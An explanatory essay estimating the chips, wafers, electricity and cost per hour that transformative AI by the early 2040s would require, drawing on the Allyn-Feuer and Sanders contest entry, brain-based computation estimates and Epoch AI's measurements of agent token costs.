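# Hardware for transformative AI by the early 2040s: computation, chips and electricity

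## What has to be counted: AI at human cost, and the units of hardware

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at human cost or less, and that people use at the scale of a workforce. Such systems need specialised chips, fast memory, buildings to house them and electricity to power and cool them. The world can add only a limited amount of each in a year, so whether transformative AI could arrive by the early 2040s depends partly on how much factories and power stations can supply.

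The date comes from a 2023 forecasting contest. One entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), put the probability at 0.4%, in large part because of hardware. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. Many of their numbers are open to dispute, but they set out a chain of quantities that leads from the work of a single AI to the output of chip factories, and the chain works just as well with other numbers.

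### The contest definition and the date

Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder that now publishes as Coefficient Giving, organised the contest. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on two questions, one of which asked how probable it was that someone would develop AGI (artificial general intelligence) by January 1, 2043. Open Philanthropy (2023) defined AGI as something like AI that people can "quickly and affordably" train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". The staff members who judged the essays put the probability of AGI by that date between about 10% and 45%. The entry by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders was not among the six winners listed in Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023). The contest received 135 entries, according to Schukraft's *Announcing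 the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

Open Philanthropy took the year 2043 from an earlier competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It called its own contest the "spiritual successor" to that competition. Nick Beckstead announced the Future Fund's competition in September 2022, with prizes of up to 1.5 million dollars for arguments that moved the fund's own probabilities far enough. He put the chance of AGI by January 1, 2043 at 20% and described the period as "the next 20 years". Open Philanthropy kept the question after FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team resigned. The date seems to have been chosen because it was a round twenty years away, not because of any milestone in chips or energy. As of October 2026, a little over sixteen of those years remain.

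Beckstead also specified that in a world with AGI, some computer program can do any job a person can do for 25 dollars an hour or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same figure to define "roughly human cost". It has to cover inference (running the AI), a share of the cost of training it, and a robot body where the job needs one. They deliberately chose a high threshold, above what 90% of the world's workers earned, because they did not want their conclusion to depend on a minor dispute about price and because they expected two decades of economic growth to make 25 dollars a more common wage. In what follows, human-cost parity, the point at which an hour of AI work costs no more than an hour of equivalent human work, means 25 dollars an hour.

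### Capable, cheap and in bulk use

People discussing AGI often conflate three situations with very different hardware requirements. The examples here are hypothetical and come from the two contests.

An AI can be capable but expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine systems as intelligent as people that advise governments, write best-selling books and publish well-cited science, but need very large amounts of computing power to train and run. A government might pay thousands of dollars an hour for such advice, but no company would pay that much to staff a call centre.

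An AI can also be cheap but capable of only some kinds of work. Self-driving vehicles that were safer than human drivers could take over every driving job, and every large website could use language models that read and wrote as well as people. Either would disrupt whole occupations but leave most kinds of work to humans.

AI counts as transformative only if it is capable, cheap and used at scale, all at the same time. Beckstead's example is an economy with companies staffed entirely by AI, including the managers, at $25 an hour or less for each job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders apply this standard strictly, so even a clear downward trend in prices pointing to cheap, capable AI a few years after 2043 would not meet it.

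The requirement of bulk use is their interpretation, which they infer from Open Philanthropy's stated interest in existential threats, and much depends on it. An AI that designed a single lethal virus would need to do it only once, so its hourly cost and the number of copies would hardly matter. They argue that a price criterion makes sense only if the worry is about AI that does ordinary economic work in enormous quantities. Beckstead's wording gives them some support, since he counted AGI as developed once AI systems power an economic transformation as deep as full substitution for human labour would bring.

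Open Philanthropy's wording is looser because it concerns what people *can* train an AI to do, and a system could meet that test while only a few thousand copies existed. On this literal reading, the cost of an hour's work still matters, but the total number of chips and power stations matters only where scarcity drives up the price. For a reader who prefers this definition, the evidence on cost is therefore more relevant and the evidence on factory output less so.

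### Computation and the machines that supply it

Training is the computation that produces a model. The developer runs data through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model each time someone gives it work. A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over every hour of work the model later does, but the cost of inference recurs with each hour.

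A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The total computation in a job, such as training an AI, is measured in FLOP. The speed of computation, such as the sustained speed needed to run an AI, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). These quantities are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10¹⁵, which is a one followed by fifteen zeros. Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

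An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) from Nvidia or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Computing power is often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, the leading accelerator of 2023. An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but only with very low-precision, eight-bit numbers and with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the multiplications by zero. Without sparsity the peak halves. The chip also loses time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that does useful work, and Google's language model PaLM reached 58% on the company's TPUs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume no sparsity and a utilisation of 50%, which leaves 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, a quarter of the peak with sparsity.

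With that number, we can calculate how many chips a job needs. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP completed in 100 days would need about 116,000 H100s, which is 10²⁷ divided by the useful speed of one chip and by the 8.6 million seconds in 100 days. Completing the same run in a year would need about 32,000.

Factories make accelerators on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 mm across. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that each wafer yields about 50 working chips. Each processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which hold the model's parameters and must deliver them fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, calls its main process for this CoWoS.

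Several of these packages go into a server. Nvidia's DGX H100 holds eight and draws up to about 11 kilowatts, twice what the eight accelerators consume alone, because the server also contains ordinary processors, fans and networking equipment. A data centre links thousands of servers so that they can work on one job, and supplies their power and cooling. A finished system needs all of these parts, so a shortage of memory or grid connections can leave working processors unused.

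### From one AI worker to wafers and gigawatts

The unit that ties this equipment to the labour market is the human-equivalent worker, the share of computing equipment that does the work of one person in real time. It need not be a separate machine. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that one gigantic chip might do the work of 1,000 people, or 1,000 cheap chips might together do the work of one. The first formula gives the cost of running such a worker:

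Cost per hour = FLOP/s per worker ÷ FLOP/s that one dollar an hour buys

For 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the second quantity at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per dollar of hourly rent. They divided the H100's useful 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by a rental price of 2.50 dollars an hour. That price was optimistically low, as the cheapest cloud offer they found in May 2023 was 4.76 dollars, but they reasoned that very large buyers would pay less. At their rate, a worker that needed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or ten H100s, would cost 25 dollars an hour, and one that needed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would cost 250 dollars.

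Computing cannot take up the whole 25 dollars, however, if the same sum must cover training and sometimes a robot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest about eight dollars for each of the three as one workable split, and eight dollars an hour bought only about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at their 2023 price. The training share follows from a simple division:

Training cost per hour = cost of the training run ÷ hours of work the model goes on to do

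A training run that cost 10 billion dollars and supported a billion hours of work would add 10 dollars to the cost of each hour. Spread over 100 billion hours, the same run would add 10 cents.

Three more formulas turn a number of workers into physical equipment:

Chips needed = workers × FLOP/s per worker ÷ useful FLOP/s per chip

Wafers needed = chips ÷ working chips per wafer

Gigawatts needed = chips × kilowatts per chip ÷ 1,000,000

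The power figure has to include more than the accelerator. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts at full load. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add the rest of the server and the cooling, subtract something for chips running below full load, and arrive at 2 kilowatts. Elsewhere in the essay they use 1.4, so the estimate is rough.

The cost and chip formulas are both proportional to the FLOP/s each worker needs, so a 100-fold error in that number produces a 100-fold error in dollars, wafers and gigawatts. By contrast, if Nvidia accepted a smaller profit on each chip, an hour of AI work would become cheaper, but the same workforce would still need as many wafers and as much electricity.

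### The reference workforce

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders derive the number of AI workers from human working hours. They count about 5 billion working people and about 10 trillion hours of paid work a year, or 2,000 hours each. If AI did a tenth of that work, it would supply 1 trillion hours. An AI worker can run day and night, so one that is busy for half of the year's 8,760 hours works about 4,400. Dividing 1 trillion by 4,400 gives roughly 230 million workers, which they round to 250 million. Later sections reuse this reference workforce of 250 million human-equivalent AI workers, each busy half the time.

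"Busy half the time" describes how many hours of the year have work in them, whereas the 50% utilisation of a chip describes how much of its peak speed it achieves while working. The number of workers needed depends a good deal on the schedule. In a second calculation, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from a world economy of 200 trillion dollars in 2042 and divide a tenth of it by 25 dollars an hour to get 800 billion hours. That is less work than before, yet they arrive at 400 million workers because the machines run only during human office hours. Employers that could queue tasks around the clock would need fewer than 125 million workers for the full trillion hours.

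The figure of 10 trillion hours looks somewhat high. According to McGill University's summary of *The global human day* (Fajzel, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023), economic activity takes up 2.6 hours per person per day worldwide. For 8 billion people, that is about 7.6 trillion hours a year. Labour force surveys point to the same total. People aged 15 and over average 24.5 hours of market work a week, according to *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and there are roughly 6 billion people in that age group.

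The excess probably comes from the count of workers. *Global time use for human-Earth system interactions* (Fajzel and Galbraith, 2026) puts the employed share of the world's population at about 40%, or 3.2 billion people; 5 billion is closer to the number of working age. On these figures, a trillion hours is about 13% of present human work instead of 10%. Population growth by 2043 will narrow the gap, and a discrepancy of a third is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computation each worker needs.

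The choice of a tenth is harder to defend with evidence, because it is a stipulation. Transformative AI must be able to do nearly all kinds of task, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require it to do only a tenth of the total volume. Anyone who thinks it should replace nearly all human labour would need to multiply the AI workforce by about ten. There is also a case for a much smaller workforce. Open Philanthropy welcomed essays about AI that automates scientific and technological research, and Beckstead thought such AI would probably count as AGI in his competition. Researchers are a small part of the world's workforce, so far fewer than 250 million AI workers could change the economy if they did only research.

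The table applies the formulas to the reference workforce, for inference only. It uses 2023 hardware and prices: each H100 provides 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, costs 2.50 dollars an hour and draws 2 kilowatts, and each wafer yields 50 chips.

| FLOP/s per worker | Computing cost per hour (dollars) | H100s for 250 million workers | Wafers | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 2.50 | 250 million | 5 million | 500 |
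| 10¹⁶ | 25 | 2.5 billion | 50 million | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 250 | 25 billion | 500 million | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2,500 | 250 billion | 5 billion | 500,000 |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report lower totals for the same inputs, for example 30 million wafers instead of 50 million at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, apparently because they assumed somewhat faster chips in that calculation. Training would add to these totals. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that one full training run supports about a billion hours of work, so a workforce that supplies a trillion hours a year would need the equivalent of 1,000 runs every year.

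## Estimates of the computation needed, based on the human brain

The formulas for cost, chips and electricity all start from the FLOP/s that one human-equivalent worker needs. One way to estimate that number is from the human brain, the only system known to do the whole range of human work. If a certain amount of arithmetic is enough to reproduce everything a brain does, the same amount is enough for an AI worker, provided that someone can create the right software. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based well-known forecasts of AI partly on estimates of when computers would match the brain's raw computing power.

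Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the brain the best starting point for estimating the computation an AI needs, though they note that an AI need not work like a brain, just as an aeroplane does not work like a bird. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gave a central estimate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is the useful speed of a single H100. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10²⁰ to 10²¹. At 2023 prices, running an AI worker would cost 2.50 dollars an hour on Carlsmith's estimate and 250,000 to 2.5 million dollars an hour on theirs.

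### Four ways to measure a brain

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any task the brain can do, not the minimum needed. He compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has one existing bridge to study. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but a cleverer design might use fewer.

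He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, across 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ junctions called synapses. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy. According to one study he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He therefore assumes an average of 0.1 to 1, which means that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.

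In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can represent with one addition, or 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP to cover details that this model omits, such as how the effect of a spike builds and fades over time. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are at least a thousand times scarcer than synapses, so this might look like a minor expense. But a simulation normally updates each neuron many times a second, whether or not it fires, and the cost depends on how much biological detail the update includes. Carlsmith gives these examples:

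| Model of a neuron | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10 million | 1 millisecond | 10²¹ |
| Detailed simulation of a branching cell | 10 billion (very rough) | uncertain | 10²⁴ |

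The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the electrical currents through a cell's membrane. Carlsmith suspects that it includes more detail than the brain's abilities depend on, and uses the 10¹⁷ FLOP/s it would require as his upper figure. For learning, he adds at most another 100 FLOP per spike, because most of the learning rules that experts described to him take only a few times as much computation as running the network. He adds nothing for the brain's other signalling mechanisms. Glia, for example, are about as numerous as neurons and probably process some information, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

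The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose function computers can already perform. Moravec estimated in 1988 that 10⁹ calculations a second could replace the retina, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and more recent models of its cells need far more arithmetic.

The brain's energy use suggests an upper limit on the computation needed to match it. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. Using the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts, Anders Sandberg calculated in 2016 that it performs at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith thinks the computation needed probably does not exceed limits of this kind, although he does not consider the argument conclusive.

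The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. AI Impacts, a research group, took the ratio of communication to arithmetic in existing computers, applied it to the brain and obtained about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions this estimate but did not check it.

He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives a less than 10% chance that they require more than 10²¹. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report his range as 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. Their summary omits the two lowest orders of magnitude he finds plausible and presents 10²¹, which he thinks the requirement probably does not exceed, as an ordinary part of the range.

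Carlsmith's figures are very uncertain. He warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates, and neuroscientists have no agreed answer. In 2020 nobody could simulate the nematode worm *C. elegans* so that it behaved like a real one in a wide range of situations, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists had published a map of their connections in 1986. Estimates therefore depend heavily on where an expert places the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed began with a simple model and wanted evidence before adding anything, while others began with the full biology and wanted evidence before leaving anything out. The second approach can produce extremely high estimates. Sandberg and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2008 that tracking the behaviour of single molecules in a brain would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

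### From 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders build on work by Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who used his analysis in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors" for AI forecasts. As they describe it, Cotra assumed 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing about once a second and performing one FLOP per firing, or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in total. In several calculations she used 10¹⁶ to leave a margin. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply both figures by about 1,000, because they believe a real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one, and by about 100, because neurons compute even when they do not fire. The result is 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

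The factor of 100 is there because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second. At each opportunity, it combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent, and both outcomes are results of that computation. They argue that counting only the spikes is like judging the size of a computer file by counting the 1s and ignoring the 0s.

This is a reasonable objection to an estimate based only on spikes, but Carlsmith counts computation per spike only at the synapses. For firing decisions, he already counts it 100 to 10,000 times a second. In case counting by spikes is wrong for synapses, he also calculates the total for one FLOP per synapse every millisecond. It comes to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, still at least 100 times less than 10²⁰. Nearly all of an estimate as high as 10²⁰ would therefore have to come from the complexity of individual neurons.

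Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offer two pieces of evidence for such complexity. The first is that a synapse contains hundreds of different proteins, which they think would be unnecessary if it only had to store a single number. This is weak evidence, because a synapse also needs proteins to maintain itself, keep its strength steady and change that strength during learning. The second is an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, published in 2021 as *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*.

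### What the single-neuron experiment found

Beniaguev and colleagues used a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal cell, a common type of neuron in the cortex. They fed random signals into its synapses and trained an artificial neural network to predict its response. Carlsmith, who discusses a 2020 version of the paper, reports that they needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. It predicted spikes accurately to the millisecond and explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. When they removed the currents associated with NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, so the difficulty came mainly from those currents.

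A network with seven layers of 128 units has roughly 900 units, which is apparently why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat a biological neuron as 1,000 times more complex than an artificial one. Carlsmith instead counts the network's arithmetic directly, at about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the cell's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Giving each of the brain's 100 billion neurons its own such network would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This total already includes the computation between spikes, because the network runs every millisecond. An estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s is not far below it.

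The experiment does not show that an AI would need such a network. The network predicted the output of a simulated neuron, not data from living cells in a dish as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say, and nobody knows how faithful such simulations are. The network's size is also only an upper bound. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller one might do the same job and released their data so that others could search for it. They also set a demanding standard by trying to match both the voltage and the exact timing of spikes, whereas in many parts of the brain only the average firing rate may matter.

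A deeper problem is that the amount of computation needed to predict something does not measure how much useful computation it performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do the supercomputer's work.

Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this more directly by trying to teach a single biological neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith would regard success as very strong evidence for the high estimates. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised him on the report, told him he very much doubted that a neuron could do it.

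The shape of neurons is another reason for doubt. A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches that can transform signals on their way to the cell body. Dario Amodei, another adviser on the report and now head of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that a branching tree cannot have more of these transformations than it has inputs. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one transformation requires 1,010 FLOP per update. Giving it ten branches, each with its own transformation, raises this to 1,120 FLOP. Even with one transformation per input, it would need only about 11 times as many FLOP as the original neuron.

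Applying that factor of 11 to the budget of one FLOP per synapse per millisecond gives roughly 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is well above Carlsmith's preferred range but below 10²⁰. Several experts were sympathetic to Amodei's argument and one was sceptical. Carlsmith adds that spikes arising within the branches can create feedback, which complicates the argument, although the tree shape still limits how much the branches can communicate. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation firing decisions require.

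### Estimates for training

Cotra mainly wanted to estimate the computation needed for training, and her "anchors" are different ways to derive that estimate from the brain. This account follows Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

- The lifetime anchor assumes that training an AI takes as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.
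- The neural-network anchors assume that an AI learns less efficiently than a child. They estimate the amount of training data from the size of the network, using the trend among existing networks, and from the time horizon, which is how long each training example lasts. A task that takes a day to complete needs far more computation per example than guessing the next word of a sentence.
- The evolutionary anchor assumes that training has to match the computation performed by all animals over the whole of evolutionary history.

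Together the anchors range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders favour the lifetime anchor because people learn their jobs within a lifetime. One objection is that evolution prepared the brain to learn, so a lifetime is only the last stage of its training. They reply that evolution passes on its results through the genome, which holds only billions of bits, too few to contain the product of so much computation. But a short result can take a lot of computation to find. Carlsmith mentions, in another context, a number of about 800 bits that took some 900 years of processor time to factor. The genome's size is therefore weak evidence of how much computation evolution needed to produce it.

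The lifetime anchor gives a much larger total with their own figure for the brain, 10²¹ FLOP/s. Thirty years at that rate is about 10³⁰ FLOP, the lower end of their range for training.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base the upper end of their range on an estimate by Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized AI chips. Cerebras had estimated that 1,000 of its machines could train a "human-scale" model in about a year. It defined this as a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, trained on about as much text as GPT-3. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders convert this to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the machine speed they quote implies closer to 1.6 × 10²⁶. They then multiply their figure by 1,000 for the complexity of real neurons, by 10 because Cerebras assumed that it could skip most of the connections without loss, and by 10,000 for the amount of data a person takes in. The result is 8 × 10³⁴, or about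 10³⁵ FLOP.

An estimate based on anatomy is that about a million nerve fibres carry information from the senses to the brain, each transmitting about 100 bits a second. Over 30 years of 16-hour days, this adds up to about 5 × 10¹⁶ bits, compared with 5 × 10¹² bits of training data for GPT-3.

The two methods give totals that differ by a factor of 100,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the higher figure more realistic, and suggest that the Cerebras estimate reflects the bottlenecks of real hardware. The gap seems to arise more simply because the higher figure treats sensory data like a language model's text. A language model runs its whole network once for each small piece of text, which they count as 16 bits. Doing the same for sensory data means running a brain-sized network about six million times per second of experience, while a real neuron can fire only about 100 times per second.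 Spread over 30 years of waking life, the resulting 8 × 10³⁴ FLOP is more than 10²⁶ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times as much as they think the brain performs. An estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP based on the brain is therefore easier to defend than one of 10³⁵, but it still depends on the disputed figure for neurons. At 2023 prices, the two totals would cost about 700 billion dollars and 70 quadrillion dollars.

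### Comparisons with machines that already work

Christiano also criticised the 2023 essay in a public exchange with Sanders. He read it as implying that a computer needs between 1 and 10 million FLOP to match each spike that arrives at a synapse. He argued that if this were true, machines should be hopelessly worse than animals wherever the two can be compared, but that they were not.

His main example was vision. On the high estimate, replacing the human visual cortex should take millions of times more computation than anyone had ever used, yet by 2023 computers matched people on a range of measurable perceptual tasks. He also pointed to robots controlled by only a few hundred thousand artificial neurons, which could grasp objects and walk roughly as competently as insects, although by the essay's estimate they should have been worse than a nematode. He thought conventional control software,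 such as Boston Dynamics used in its walking robots, outperformed small animals with close to one FLOP per synapse.

Christiano also argued that a machine could be as useful as a neuron without reproducing it exactly. For the high estimate to be right, each neuron would have to carry out a huge calculation internally and then send very little information to its neighbours. He could think of no useful purpose for this, and engineers rarely design computations that way, but he did not claim to have ruled it out. Leaving aside how well machine learning had worked, he thought roughly even odds would be more appropriate than the confidence he saw in the essay.

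Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer did not hold several of the views Christiano attributed to them. He said they did not believe that AI had to simulate neurons precisely, and they expected it to surpass the brain at more and more tasks, as it already had at some. He also rejected Christiano's inference that GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. These answers are consistent with a later part of the essay, which allows that AI may need much less computation than a brain. Christiano acknowledged that some of his criticism had overlooked that part.

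None of this explains why machines can see and walk with so little computation if brains use so much. Either 10²⁰ FLOP/s is too high an estimate for the brain, or the brain is a poor guide to what machines need. Both possibilities suggest that machines need less than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, at least for the abilities that Christiano compared. But recognising objects in pictures is only part of what the visual cortex does, and we can infer little from vision or walking about the computation needed to manage a building site or run a laboratory.

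### From the brain's computation to an AI's

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow that an AI might need either more or less computation than a brain. It might need more because evolution has had a very long time to make brains efficient, while the first version of any technology tends to be inefficient. Engineers still struggle to match muscles and photosynthesis, for example. It might need less because a few thousand transistors can do arithmetic that occupies billions of neurons in a person. An AI that answers telephones also does not need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, which a human call-centre worker cannot switch off. AI systems also learn largely from words and records, in which people have already condensed much of their raw experience.

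They see no way to decide between these considerations, so they give a probability of 10% to each of ten possibilities: 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less, each power of ten from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴, and 10²⁵ or more. This distribution is one of the two inputs to their 16% estimate that AI will cost as little as a human by 2043. They are also more than 99% sure that, if AI becomes that cheap in time, it will be because it needs far less computation than a brain.

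They describe the distribution as extremely optimistic because it gives a 20% chance that AI will need a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. Christiano thought that 20% was too low, since it has to account for both the possibility that they overestimated the brain's computation and twenty years of better algorithms. He considered thousandfold improvements over such a period common in software.

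Their question differs from Carlsmith's in a way that justifies some higher numbers. Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough with the right software, however hard that software is to create, while they ask how much the first workable systems will use. Even so, the position of their distribution depends on the figure for the brain at its centre. If we move the same ten equal shares down by five orders of magnitude, to surround 10¹⁵ instead of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the chance that a worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less rises from 10% to 60%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the computing for an hour of AI work cost only 25 dollars at the prices they assumed for 2023.

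## Estimates of the computation needed, based on existing AI systems

The AI agents that companies now use every day offer a second way to estimate how much computation an AI worker needs. An agent is a language model that does a task in many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting its own mistakes. Engineers can count the arithmetic an agent performs, which nobody can do for a brain. But no existing agent can do nearly all human work, so the count applies to a less able worker than the one in the contest definition.

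### Operations per token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each parameter used to process a token contributes one multiplication and one addition, so a model performs about two FLOP per active parameter per token. Only active parameters are counted because many recent models use only a small part of their network for any one token.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, applied this rule to Kimi K2.6 in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Moonshot, has published its parameters. It has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, so each token takes about 64 billion FLOP. The model also compares each token with the text before it, called the context. The example below leaves out this additional arithmetic, which grows with the length of the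 context.

The computation for a worker then follows from the number of tokens that an hour of work takes:

FLOP/s per worker = 2 × active parameters × tokens processed per hour of work ÷ 3,600

If an agent writes 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users find acceptable, it writes 126,000 tokens an hour. Epoch AI assumes that in typical coding work an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes. That adds 3.15 million tokens, for a total of about 3.3 million an hour. Each token takes 64 billion FLOP, so the agent needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 6% of the useful speed of one H100. If it can reuse stored results for 80% of what it reads, as Epoch AI assumes when it estimates prices, it needs only about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

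Both numbers are lower than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and less than a millionth of the 10²⁰ FLOP/s that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders favour.

Estimating how many agents one chip can serve provides a check on the arithmetic. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 running on all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, and adjusted the result to match real test runs. It estimated that the chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second with 25,000 input tokens per request. At 35 tokens a second per agent, that is enough for about 170 million agents, or 50 per chip. Each chip has the arithmetic power of roughly two and a half H100s, so an agent uses about 5 × 10¹³ useful FLOP/s.

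Longer contexts raise this number sharply. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the same chips could produce only 500 million output tokens a second, enough for 14 million agents, and each agent would take up about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes that every request processes its input from scratch, so this figure probably overstates the computation needed for an agent that can reuse its processing of earlier input.

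### The price of an hour

Epoch AI calculates that 300 dollars buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, or 5 million from Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model from Anthropic, with the accompanying input tokens included in the price. At those prices, the agent in the example costs about 1.50 dollars an hour with Kimi K2.6 and 7.50 dollars with Claude, compared with 25 dollars at human-cost parity.

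The lower price is still about ten times what the arithmetic alone would cost at the 2023 rental rate. Part of the difference probably comes from chips sitting idle or waiting for data from memory, and part from older machines. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, replays real coding sessions on different hardware to measure how many agents each type can serve at an acceptable speed. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once, while an H200, a 2023 design with more memory than the H100, served 1.4.

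Whether 1.50 dollars an hour is cheap depends on how much work the agent completes in that time. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. One agent producing 35 tokens a second would match that in an eight-hour day. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to 300 dollars a day on tokens. Over eight hours that is 37.50 dollars an hour, which is already above human-cost parity and would pay for about 25 agents running at once at Kimi K2.6 prices.

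These engineers are still employed, so the companies are buying tokens to assist them. The companies evidently think the help is worth the money, but their spending cannot be used to infer how many tokens it would take to do the whole job without the engineer. Use has also not stabilized. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

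### Long tasks and failed attempts

An agent's cost can be compared with a person's only if both finish the same task. Long tasks put the agent at a disadvantage, partly because its context grows. Kimi K2.6 needs about 12 times as much hardware per output token at 128,000 input tokens as at 25,000. If prices rose in proportion, an hour of agent work would cost about $18 instead of $1.50.

Failure can raise the cost much more. If an agent costs 1.50 dollars an hour and completes half of the one-hour tasks it attempts, it needs two attempts on average, so each completed task costs 3 dollars. On an eight-hour task, with the same even chance of a fatal mistake in every hour, the agent would succeed once in 256 attempts. If each attempt ran to the end, one success would cost about 3,000 dollars, compared with 200 dollars for a person paid 25 dollars an hour.

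If someone could reliably check the work after each hour, however, the agent would repeat only the hours that went wrong, and the whole task would cost about 24 dollars. The numbers are invented, and real agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, but the example shows why the cost of agents depends heavily on whether anyone can check unfinished work cheaply. Checking is easier for software, which often comes with automatic tests, than for a negotiation or a building plan, which usually does not.

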